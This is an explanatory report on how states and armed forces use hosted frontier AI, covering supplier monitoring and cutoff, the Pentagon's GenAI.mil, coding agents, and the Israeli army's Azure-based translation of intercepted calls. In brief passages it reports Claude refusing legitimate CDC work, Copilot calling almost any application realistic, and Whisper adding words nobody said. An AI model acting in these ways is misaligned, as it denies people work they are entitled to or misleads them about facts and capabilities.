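# Military and state uses of frontier AI through remote access

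## What remote model access is and how to judge its value

Remote model access is the use, over a network, of an artificial intelligence model that runs on someone else's servers. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot has it. Armed forces and intelligence services have it too. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, says US national security agencies use them for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

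Most of the models concerned are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, including computer code, in response to instructions. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which lets others run these open-weight models without the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) private and sell access to the models. Their customers send requests to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers or a cloud company's.

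Through remote access, a state can use some of the strongest AI without building it, and for some kinds of work that is nearly all it needs. Other work also requires private data, connections to the state's own systems, or a model that keeps working when the connection is lost, and these are harder to obtain than remote access. Telling these kinds of work apart, and finding out how far a supplier or a government can control access, requires some knowledge of what data passes between the user and the model.

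### What happens in a request

The customer's software connects to the model through an application programming interface, or API. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes how this works on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models. The software sends a prompt containing instructions, the text to work on, and perhaps a few examples of good answers. A separate setting controls how random the reply is. The server runs the model and sends text back. The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat program hides this from its user by resending the whole conversation at every turn.

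Customers can use their own material with a remote model through two techniques. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches an index of private documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. In fine-tuning, the customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and the service adjusts a small part of the model's parameters to fit them. The altered model stays on the supplier's servers, where the customer calls it like any other. Agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, use the same exchange of inputs and replies. The model's reply names a software tool, and a program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new input.

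All of this reaches the supplier in readable form. Encryption protects a request in transit, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. How much the supplier then keeps depends on its terms. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and for longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI considers it necessary to protect its services or third parties. Some customers get "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of those logs. Several of the more advanced features aren't covered, and uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs stay on OpenAI's systems until someone deletes them, so customers who build more on the service leave more data there. Even where Anthropic has agreed not to store prompts or answers, it keeps the results of the automated classifiers that screen them for misuse.

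Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' data retention for the company's most capable class of models, including for customers who reach them through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds. Anthropic requires this because some misuse shows only across many requests. A user may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and a state espionage campaign may look harmless when each prompt is viewed alone. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it when automated systems flag it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, with a gradual rollout from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*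 (2026) similarly previews automated checks across several interactions, which the company says remain compatible with zero retention.

Suppliers can also refuse requests by training the model to decline them or by using separate filters to block prompts or answers. Microsoft filters both in real time. Refusals also affect legitimate state users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, encountered refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access.

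Finally, the supplier can close an account or withdraw a service from everyone. Anthropic says that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI shut down its API for generating video, for all customers, on 24 September 2026. At no point in any of this does the customer receive the weights. When access ends, it keeps its own software and the answers it has collected, and it has no model. (It may have used the answers to train another model in imitation of the first, a practice known as distillation.)

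### Five ways to supply a model

The public API is the simplest form of supply, and the one in which the developer has most control. States have four others.

| Way of supply | Where the model runs | Who can monitor use | Who can cut off use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The developer's servers | The developer | The developer |
| Government account on a commercial cloud | The cloud company's servers, often in regions reserved for government | The cloud company, within its terms; the developer where those terms give it a role | The cloud company; the developer through its contract with the cloud company |
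| Isolated cloud | A data centre with no link to the public internet | The state and its contractors; the developer only if the deployment gives it a role | The state and whoever operates the cloud; the developer only if the deployment or the contract allows it |
| Weights held by the customer | The customer's own servers | The customer | The customer |
| Onboard model | The drone, vehicle or weapon itself | Whoever operates the device | Whoever operates the device |

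A government account can look much like a public one to the user, but the network and terms differ. Microsoft routes requests from Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies, to the OpenAI models over its own backbone network instead of the public internet. It also keeps some of its abuse monitoring off there and makes customers responsible for their own safeguards. The available models may also be older. In mid-2025, the newest model Microsoft listed for reserved capacity in its US government regions was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

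Isolated clouds, also called air-gapped clouds, are used for classified work. A model in an isolated cloud is still hosted, and the analyst's software still calls it through an API over a closed network, but the developer may be unable to see any of its use. Anthropic is in this position at the Pentagon, according to facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in August 2026. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or a main contractor, it cannot view prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's limits on use are contractual promises that it has no technical means to enforce. It also cannot push updates, because each new version is a new model that the cloud providers and the department test before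 putting it to use. Its remaining control is that it can decline to supply the next model.

Isolation alone does not determine how much a supplier can see, however. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in classified environments in which OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, keeps security-cleared staff involved and may end the contract if the government breaks it. (Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) OpenAI was defending the contract in public when it gave this account, and it did not say how much of the traffic its staff would see. If the account is right, two suppliers to the same customer can see very different amounts of what that customer does.

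When a state keeps a model's weights on its own servers, no supplier can monitor its use or cut off its access. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) surveys national model projects around the world and lists data protection and less reliance on foreign technology among the main motives. Some projects train a model from scratch, while others fine-tune an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. Either way, the state needs money, computing power and staff, and it usually ends up with a weaker model.

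An onboard model needs no connection while it works, but it has to fit on a computer the machine can carry. OpenAI excluded onboard use from its Pentagon agreement and argues that its models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would have to run them on the device. The argument holds for a weapon that must work without a connection, but it is weaker for one that stays connected, because a hosted model could in principle send it instructions. In that case, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers and its contract.

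### Five questions for every case

How much a state gains from remote access depends on the task at least as much as on the model. The same five questions apply to each use:

1. Does the task tolerate delay and a lost connection?
2. May the data leave the user's network?
3. Do prompts suffice, or does the task need integration with other systems, private data or retraining?
4. Can someone catch errors before they do harm?
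5. How much better is the hosted frontier model than an open-weight one?

A staff paper can wait until engineers repair a cable, but a drone under radio jamming can't wait for a connection. Johansson and Riihonen cite recent breaks in undersea cables to show that even regional cloud services depend on long-distance links, and they doubt that units in the field could rely on these services. An isolated cloud keeps the data inside a closed network, but soldiers still need a connection to reach it.

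Secrecy rules can exclude the public API however good the model is. In the United States, Claude was approved in June 2025 for the highest levels of cloud security below classified work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California; classified material has to go to systems built for it. For other countries, it also matters where data is stored and processed. OpenAI lets customers choose among ten regions to store their data in, but it runs models inside the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates, so a British or Japanese ministry could store its data at home and still have its prompts processed abroad.

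Opinions differ sharply on what a task needs besides prompts. A model that can summarise other kinds of document can often summarise a mission report, so bare access can be useful for some military work. For tasks involving radar returns or the formats of a particular command system, the state needs its own data and engineers, and it has to expose more to the supplier to make use of them. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes a broader claim, that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from, and gives this as the reason commercial laboratories work with militaries to fine-tune general models on military data. This is too strong as a general rule. If it were true of every task, bare access would be worth little for anything specifically military.

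Errors also matter more in some uses than in others. An officer who has the time and makes the effort can check a summary against the original, but it is too late to check a target label once the missile has been launched. Agents make errors harder to catch because they act on them before a person has read anything.

The comparison with open-weight models asks about uplift, meaning how much more a user achieves with the model than with the best alternative. Open-weight models trail the hosted frontier by a margin that keeps shifting. Where they do a task nearly as well, access to a frontier model adds little, and cutting off that access denies little. (Whether export law treats remote access as an export at all is a separate question, which a June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised.)

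### The Tampere study

Johansson and Riihonen, of Tampere University in Finland, made one of the few attempts to examine military uses of a commercial cloud one by one, and presented it at a NATO research symposium in May 2025. They first questioned Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, about a long list of military applications, asking about each until the answers contained nothing new. They also gave it a few tasks to perform. They then read the documentation of Azure's language services to see which of those applications a developer could build with those services, but did not build any themselves.

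Copilot summarised well. It condensed a handbook and a mission report while keeping the essential points, and it turned thousands of lines of dialogue from a public transcript of a drone operation into a coherent incident report. Johansson and Riihonen conclude that summarising and generating text are feasible with very little development effort and have many direct military uses. These include writing training material and situation reports, handling records, and inventing opponents for simulations, where a model's tendency to make things up can even help. They saw little promise in real-time monitoring of network traffic, and they doubted that a language model adds much to existing logistics tools.

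The researchers also had a good deal of trouble with Copilot, which gave different answers to the same question on different days. It refused to process PDF files in one conversation and handled them in another. When asked about existing military systems for tracking records, it cited irrelevant sources, and after several corrections it told the researchers to do their own research. They call it a "yes man" because it described almost any application they named as realistic.

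That last observation counts against the method. A model's opinion of its own uses is poor evidence, as the two researchers plainly noticed. The more useful findings come from the few tasks they set, though they report no scores for them. The capability findings also rest on an older model, whose training data ended in October 2023. Stronger models have replaced it several times since, so the study can support claims about what already worked but is weak evidence that a task is still out of reach.

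The two researchers' worries about the cloud depend much less on the model. The service receives prompts as clear text. Retrieval indirectly exposes a larger private database, and fine-tuning requires uploading still more data. The OpenAI models on Azure had no local version, so an alliance such as NATO would have to build an enormous private cloud or rely on commercial regional ones, and either could become unreachable. Smaller language tools, such as those that pick out names and places in a text, could run on a disconnected local server. Azure also screened training data for violent content and stopped the job when it found too much. That could be a problem for an army, though the researchers expected that a buyer could negotiate the screening's removal.

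Three of the five questions have favorable answers for summarizing a mission report. The summary can wait a few minutes, a prompt is enough, and an officer who knows the mission can spot mistakes. Whether the report may leave the network depends on its classification and on the form of supply. Johansson and Riihonen did not test an open-weight model, so their study provides no evidence of the margin over one.

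## Office work and programming on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

Drafting and summarising need little beyond a prompt, so office work is the obvious place to look for gains from access to a model alone. On 9 December 2025 the US Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a website where its very large workforce of military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models for unclassified work. In a memo that day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to use it, as Arroyo reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025).

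### The platform and its users

Users log on with a common access card, the department's identity card (Federal Times, *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use*, 2025). The first model on the site was Gemini for Government, which Google runs on its own commercial cloud (Google Cloud, 2025). The platform has Impact Level 5 in the Pentagon's grading of cloud services. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes this as the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. Staff may therefore enter controlled unclassified information, but not classified information.

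Gemini was the only chatbot on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. The Pentagon announced xAI's Grok in January 2026 and OpenAI's ChatGPT in February, but staff could not use either until 31 August. Claude was also due to be added, but a dispute over contract terms ended the plan. The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular task. The Department of War says it is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that more features will follow.

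GenAI.mil passed one million users in its first two months, and by May 2026 it had 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, 2026). The Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in July. In September, an official said the platform had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

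These counts are weak evidence of how much anyone uses the platform. The May figures work out at about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. That is hard to believe, because even one prompt a day from each of them would have produced 57 million prompts in less than six weeks. The figure more likely covers everyone who had ever logged on, which is how the department described its count of 1.6 million later that month. September's weekly figure, if it means what it appears to mean, is much better evidence of regular use.

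Officials support their claims that GenAI.mil saves time mostly with anecdotes. Michael said that staff could load their papers into the platform and have a draft of an annual report to Congress after five hours of work instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) relays a similar story from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, about a short-handed team that called its AI-assisted report to Congress its best in five years. Neither man identified the report, and both were promoting the platform. Glassman added that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. Such gains are hard to measure, but a department with three million staff could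 time a few hundred of them on ordinary tasks with and without the model. The savings officials have announced do not come from such a comparison, and no published audit supports them.

Users' accounts are mixed. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* includes early reactions praising the platform for writing memos, slides and award packages. Other users asked what it offered beyond earlier military chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, and one defense official called GenAI.mil "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

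By September, staff could choose from three companies' models, and opinions of GenAI.mil still differed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes two officials who spoke anonymously. One uses GenAI.mil for anything possible and turns away staff who have not run their work through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the tasks presumably differ, since controlled information should not be on a home computer. The official complained specifically that GenAI.mil had no API access, that it offered no way to build agents, and that the model could not work inside the official's inbox.

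### Agents without an API

The complaint about agents seems to contradict the Pentagon's figures. Glassman said in April that the workforce had built 100,000 agents, apparently in about two weeks. In June the Department of War claimed "hundreds of thousands". That may be too high, since a few days later the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, was still saying more than 100,000 (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In July a Pentagon team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build more.

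The most likely explanation is that the two sides mean different things by "agent". In March 2026, Google added a feature called Agent Designer to Gemini on the platform. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, explains that users can create an assistant without programming by describing in ordinary language what it should do. Kelly's examples are assistants that draft papers for people to read before a meeting, list the action items from a call, or break a large project into steps. Such assistants can save some typing, and they take so little effort to make that 100,000 in two weeks is believable. The official was probably thinking of agents that work on mail, files or code through an API, which GenAI.mil did not offer.

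The difference matters because a chatbot user has to move all the information by hand. Suppose an officer has to answer twenty emails asking about the state of various vehicles. With a chatbot, the officer opens an email, finds the right maintenance record, uploads it, writes a prompt, reads the answer, pastes it into a reply, and repeats this for each email. The model takes only seconds to answer, so a faster or more capable one would save the officer very little time. With an API, a program can pass each email to the model, which uses a tool to request the maintenance record from the program. The model then writes a reply, which is saved in the drafts folder. The officer still has to check all twenty replies, but no longer has to find the records or copy and paste the answers.

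The gap is even wider in programming. A coding agent opens the files it needs, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for many rounds before anyone checks its work. A programmer with only a chat window has to paste in every file and error by hand, and usually gives the model less of the surrounding code than it needs.

The Pentagon knows it has to connect its models to its data and is spending heavily to do so. In June it began feeding its policy search engine, GAMECHANGER, into Gemini. The following month it gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The data itself also needs work. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, handles about 13 billion transactions. In MeriTalk's *DOD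 Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), its chief information officer describes an effort to replace scattered systems with a single authoritative source. A model subscription costs very little compared with this work and doesn't reduce the amount the department has to do.

Connecting a model to an organisation's data also creates a secrecy problem that a chat window mostly avoids. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gives a hypothetical case. A military organisation lets a model read its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, each of which it protects correctly. Someone then asks which units will struggle to be ready over the next 60 days. The answer would show the force's weak points, and it may be more sensitive than any of the source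 documents. Lee's company sells security products, but this seems a real reason for the department to go slowly with a system that is allowed to hold only unclassified data.

### What coding agents add

The best measurements of the value of connected models all come from civilian software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, both of which can edit code directly.

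Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. AI didn't necessarily cause all of the rise, because other things at the company changed over the same year. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, and set the change against that of other developers in the same calendar month whose use had not changed. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice, which is plausible, since the rise was about 12% when a developer first took up AI and grew with months of use. However, developers chose when to start, so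 the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

The pull requests also became larger, which makes it less likely that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adoption raised output by 44% in the company's repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12% and could have been due to chance. Armed forces maintain a lot of old software, so the lower figure may be closer to what many of their programmers would see.

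In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) ask how much of the extra code written with AI tools ends up in finished software. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

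The effects shrink at each step towards the finished product. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents all in use, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps rose in none of them. The doubling in merged pull requests that He and colleagues measured falls in the middle of this sequence, since merged code has yet to be released.

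Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production function in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose, for illustration, that code *X* and human effort *H* carry equal weight at one stage. With an elasticity of 0.25, output *Y* is then

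*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the supply of code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the supply of code alone raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to review, test and release the code at the old speed.

He and colleagues studied a company at such a stage and found that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company responded mainly by handing review to other AI tools, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reversals of merged code did not become more common, which is somewhat reassuring, but the study could not detect security flaws or failures in operation.

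Neither study covers military software, and Demirer and colleagues say theirs leaves out most software written for internal use, which is mostly what a defence ministry needs. Their figure for releases is therefore a poor forecast for the Pentagon. Their reasoning about bottlenecks is more useful, because military software has to pass more human checks than the average GitHub project.

### What cheap code leaves undone

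Before a new program may run on the Pentagon's networks, an official has to grant it an authority to operate, which is a formal acceptance of its security risks. Edwards reports a pilot in which AI agents do part of the paperwork for the application, and Stanley said that generative AI could take over many of the compliance tasks for which people now type out "massive pages of documents". That could shorten the queue considerably. But the official still has to judge whether the documents are true, which is harder if agents write both the code and the evidence that it is safe.

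Programmers can use AI on classified code only if the model runs in an isolated cloud. Stanley says the department wants to take GenAI.mil to higher levels of classification, and Valinsky reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that it already has agreements with seven companies for AI on its classified networks. An agreement alone doesn't give a coding agent the other things it needs there, which are the source files, the software that builds the program, and a safe place to run tests.

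Testing can also remain as slow as before. A coding agent can run thousands of tests on an office program overnight, but software for a radio or a missile has to work on the actual equipment, which may be available only a few days a year and may need a crew and a test range. A good simulator helps, but someone has to build it and show that it behaves like the real equipment.

Well-documented military projects that used coding agents are hard to find. The nearest cases come from the Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force, which places technical experts in military units to adapt AI tools to the units' work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, told a conference that an agent the team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the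 White House's World Cup task force, cut the time to produce an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The Army also built a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, in less than three months to answer recruiters' questions from approved guidance.

These are working tools that contain a language model, and there is no public evidence that a coding agent wrote them. The time savings are Hetrick's own figures, and no method has been published for them. His account of how the cyber agent was developed is more informative. He says the team worked in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside the people whose work the tool was meant to speed up, and then relied on the cyber officers involved to spread it to others.

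## Translating and searching intercepted communications

Translation needs even less integration than office work. A model can translate a message from Arabic into Hebrew or English without access to anyone's inbox or records. This also eases a long-standing shortage of linguists in intelligence services. The services can often intercept more than their linguists can read, so someone has to decide in advance whose calls and messages the linguists will review.

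The best-documented case is the Israeli military's use of Azure during the war in Gaza. The evidence comes mainly from leaked Microsoft and Israeli Defense Ministry records and from unnamed officers. Both the military and Microsoft dispute some of it.

### From a phone call to a target

The process starts when Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, intercepts phone calls and text messages from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. A cloud subscription does not help with interception, which an army must do before it has anything to translate.

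Azure comes in when the unit has to store what it has collected. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people whom it had listed as suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation carried out with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. With that space the unit could begin storing the calls of millions of people. Several sources gave its goal as "a million calls an hour". (Microsoft says that Nadella attended for ten minutes and that its leadership did not support any such project.)

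By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. If it were all audio, that would be roughly 200 million hours, or about 100,000 years of full-time listening for one person. The leaked files do not show how much of the data belongs to Unit 8200, and dozens of other Israeli units also use Azure. Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud* puts the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

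Speech recognition then turns the audio into text, and a translation model turns the Arabic into Hebrew, so an officer who speaks no Arabic can search a phone call like any other document. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how one Israeli intelligence officer uses Azure to search large collections of text for terms and patterns, such as a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or passages in which people give each other directions.

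In the last step, the army compares what it finds with its own targeting systems, which can help locate the speakers. It also starts from the targeting systems and goes back to the intercepts. (The American Maven system, which combines many kinds of data for strikes, does related work.) Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

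### What the army bought

Translation made up about half of the Defense Ministry's average monthly consumption of AI services in the first year of the war, according to purchase records described in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. OpenAI's GPT-4, the frontier model of the day, made up about a quarter, and the rest included a speech-to-text tool and a tool for analysing documents. Because the records list translation separately from GPT-4, most of the translation was probably ordinary machine translation, which cloud companies sold well before they sold chatbots.

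Consumption in October 2023 was seven times what it had been in the month before the war, and by March 2024 it was 64 times as high, according to +972 Magazine. Mednick and colleagues give a much larger increase for March 2024, to nearly 200 times the earlier level. The two figures come from different records, and Mednick and colleagues used internal Microsoft data. +972 Magazine's baseline is the whole month before the war, while theirs is a period before the week leading up to the attack of 7 October.

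If AP and +972 counted the same thing in March 2024, AP's baseline was about a third of +972's. That is plausible, because the army only began buying GPT-4 in August 2023 and its use may have been rising every week. The two outlets may also have counted different things, such as money and requests. Both multiples start from a low base, and neither gives the amount of text the army processed, so they are better evidence of a sudden change than of its size.

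About a third of the purchases were for isolated systems, which makes combat or intelligence use more likely than if everything had run on the ordinary cloud. The records do not show what each unit did with the tools, or whether GPT-4 ran on the isolated systems. In 2024 the army said its classified information stayed on its own segregated networks. But according to the Guardian's part of the later investigation, Unit 8200 told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data, including secret and top secret material, to Azure.

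The ministry also paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. An officer who had worked with the company's developers before the war described them as if they were soldiers in his unit. Although a prompt is enough to process a single message, the army needed engineers and a special storage area to process a population's phone calls.

### A million messages for $1,800

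Providers of hosted models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose an intelligence service has a million intercepted messages of 150 tokens each, the translations are as long as the originals, and a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The 150 million input tokens would cost $300 and the output $1,500, for a total of $1,800. Adding 200 tokens of instructions to every message, perhaps with a glossary of slang, would raise the total by $400.

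A linguist who spent two minutes on each of a million intercepted messages would need more than 33,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. An intelligence service could hire more linguists, but it would have to find them, give them security clearances and train them in the dialect. If few of the country's citizens speak the language, the service might not find enough linguists at any salary.

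At $1,800 per million, the service can translate everything before deciding what to read. This changes both how much text it can process and who comes under surveillance. Unit 8200 used to store the calls of people it already suspected, but with an archive of nearly everyone's calls, it can search for new suspects. It can also search for a reason to suspect someone the army already wants to arrest. An officer who had served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that when there wasn't a good enough reason for an arrest, the archive was where they found "the excuse".

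Unit 8200 gave limited storage as its reason for turning to Microsoft. In AURDIP's *‘A million calls an hour’*, which reprints the Guardian's account, intelligence sources say that the military's servers had too little space and computing power for an entire population's calls. One source thought that buying servers would have been considerably cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft. If so, Israel could have built much the same archive without the cloud, and chose it because it was faster or easier to win support for inside the army.

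### Mistakes in the text

Errors can enter at every step and carry through to later ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can add text that nobody said, including violent rhetoric. This fault is especially serious in a system that searches for threats. The data that Mednick and colleagues reviewed do not show which OpenAI models the army used, so Whisper may not have been among them.

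The evidence of translation errors is more direct, though thin. One intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, speaking on Democracy Now!, recalled a case from AP's reporting in which software mistranslated a word meaning something like "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. She was speaking from memory, so the details may be wrong. Two former senior military leaders cited by the NZ Herald said an internal Israeli audit also found that some AI systems for Arabic failed to interpret key slang words and phrases, though those may have been the army's own systems. None of these accounts includes an error rate, and all concern models that are now at least two years old.

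The army says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. A suspect's profile lists intercepted calls with the time, names and numbers, but an officer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see the translated transcript, and may not do so when in a hurry. The reports that reached commanders did not indicate whether a human analyst or an AI system had produced a finding, so commanders could not tell which findings to query.

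Even diligent checkers see only the messages that a search marks as suspicious. If it marks 1 percent of the million messages, an Arabic speaker could check all 10,000 in about 330 hours, or two months' work, and would catch many of the false alarms. Nobody would check the other 990,000. If the model has mistranslated the slang in a real threat as something harmless, the search will miss the message and no linguist will see it. The service can estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the unmarked messages, but because threats are rare, the sample would have to be very large.

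Checking a translation also matters more for some decisions than for others. A bad translation that sends a linguist back to the recording wastes a few minutes, but one that could contribute to an airstrike has to be checked before the strike. The army says that its analysts examine targets independently, together with high-ranking officers. That review can catch a mistranslation only if someone involved checks the original Arabic.

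### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft publicly acknowledged its part in the war on 15 May 2025, saying that it had sold the Israeli military software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, but had found no evidence to date that anyone had used these to target or harm people in Gaza. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025), by the same AP team, reports that Microsoft also conceded that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers or know how they use its products through other cloud companies. Perhaps a third of the army's purchases went to isolated systems, so Microsoft's finding shows very little about how the army used what it bought.

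The Guardian published its account of the stored phone calls on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibit such use. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services by Israel's Defense Ministry. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of one unit's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, which the Guardian identified as Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

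The September decision concerned whether the ministry had used Azure for mass surveillance, which was a different question from the one addressed in May, so it did not overturn the May statement. In response to the August investigation, the army had said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own accounts.

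Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content, out of respect for customers' privacy, and had relied instead on financial statements, internal documents and messages between employees for its review. He thanked the Guardian for its sources, who had information that Microsoft could not look up. A supplier that does not access a customer's content can see how much storage and translation the customer buys, but must infer what is being stored and translated.

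One intelligence source told +972 that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told what the project was, but could easily guess when the unit said it had audio files and no storage space left. The head of the subsidiary left the company in May 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* relays a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

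Unit 8200 had probably moved the intercepted calls before Microsoft acted. The calls had been in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, according to excerpts of the Guardian's reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Reporter.gr reported that the unit moved the data out of the European Union immediately after the Guardian's report. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, but nobody has publicly confirmed where it is now. Amazon was an easy choice because it already supplied the Israeli government, and sources in the unit said they had bought similar services from it before.

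The unit therefore lost a supplier and presumably had to do some engineering work, but it kept its archive. Closing an account has a greater effect when the customer depends on a model that only one company offers. That was hardly the case for transcription or translation, where the alternatives included open-weight models such as Whisper.

Storing the data in Europe also exposed Israel to European law, as its Justice Ministry had warned in 2022. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the stored calls. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also documents the case.

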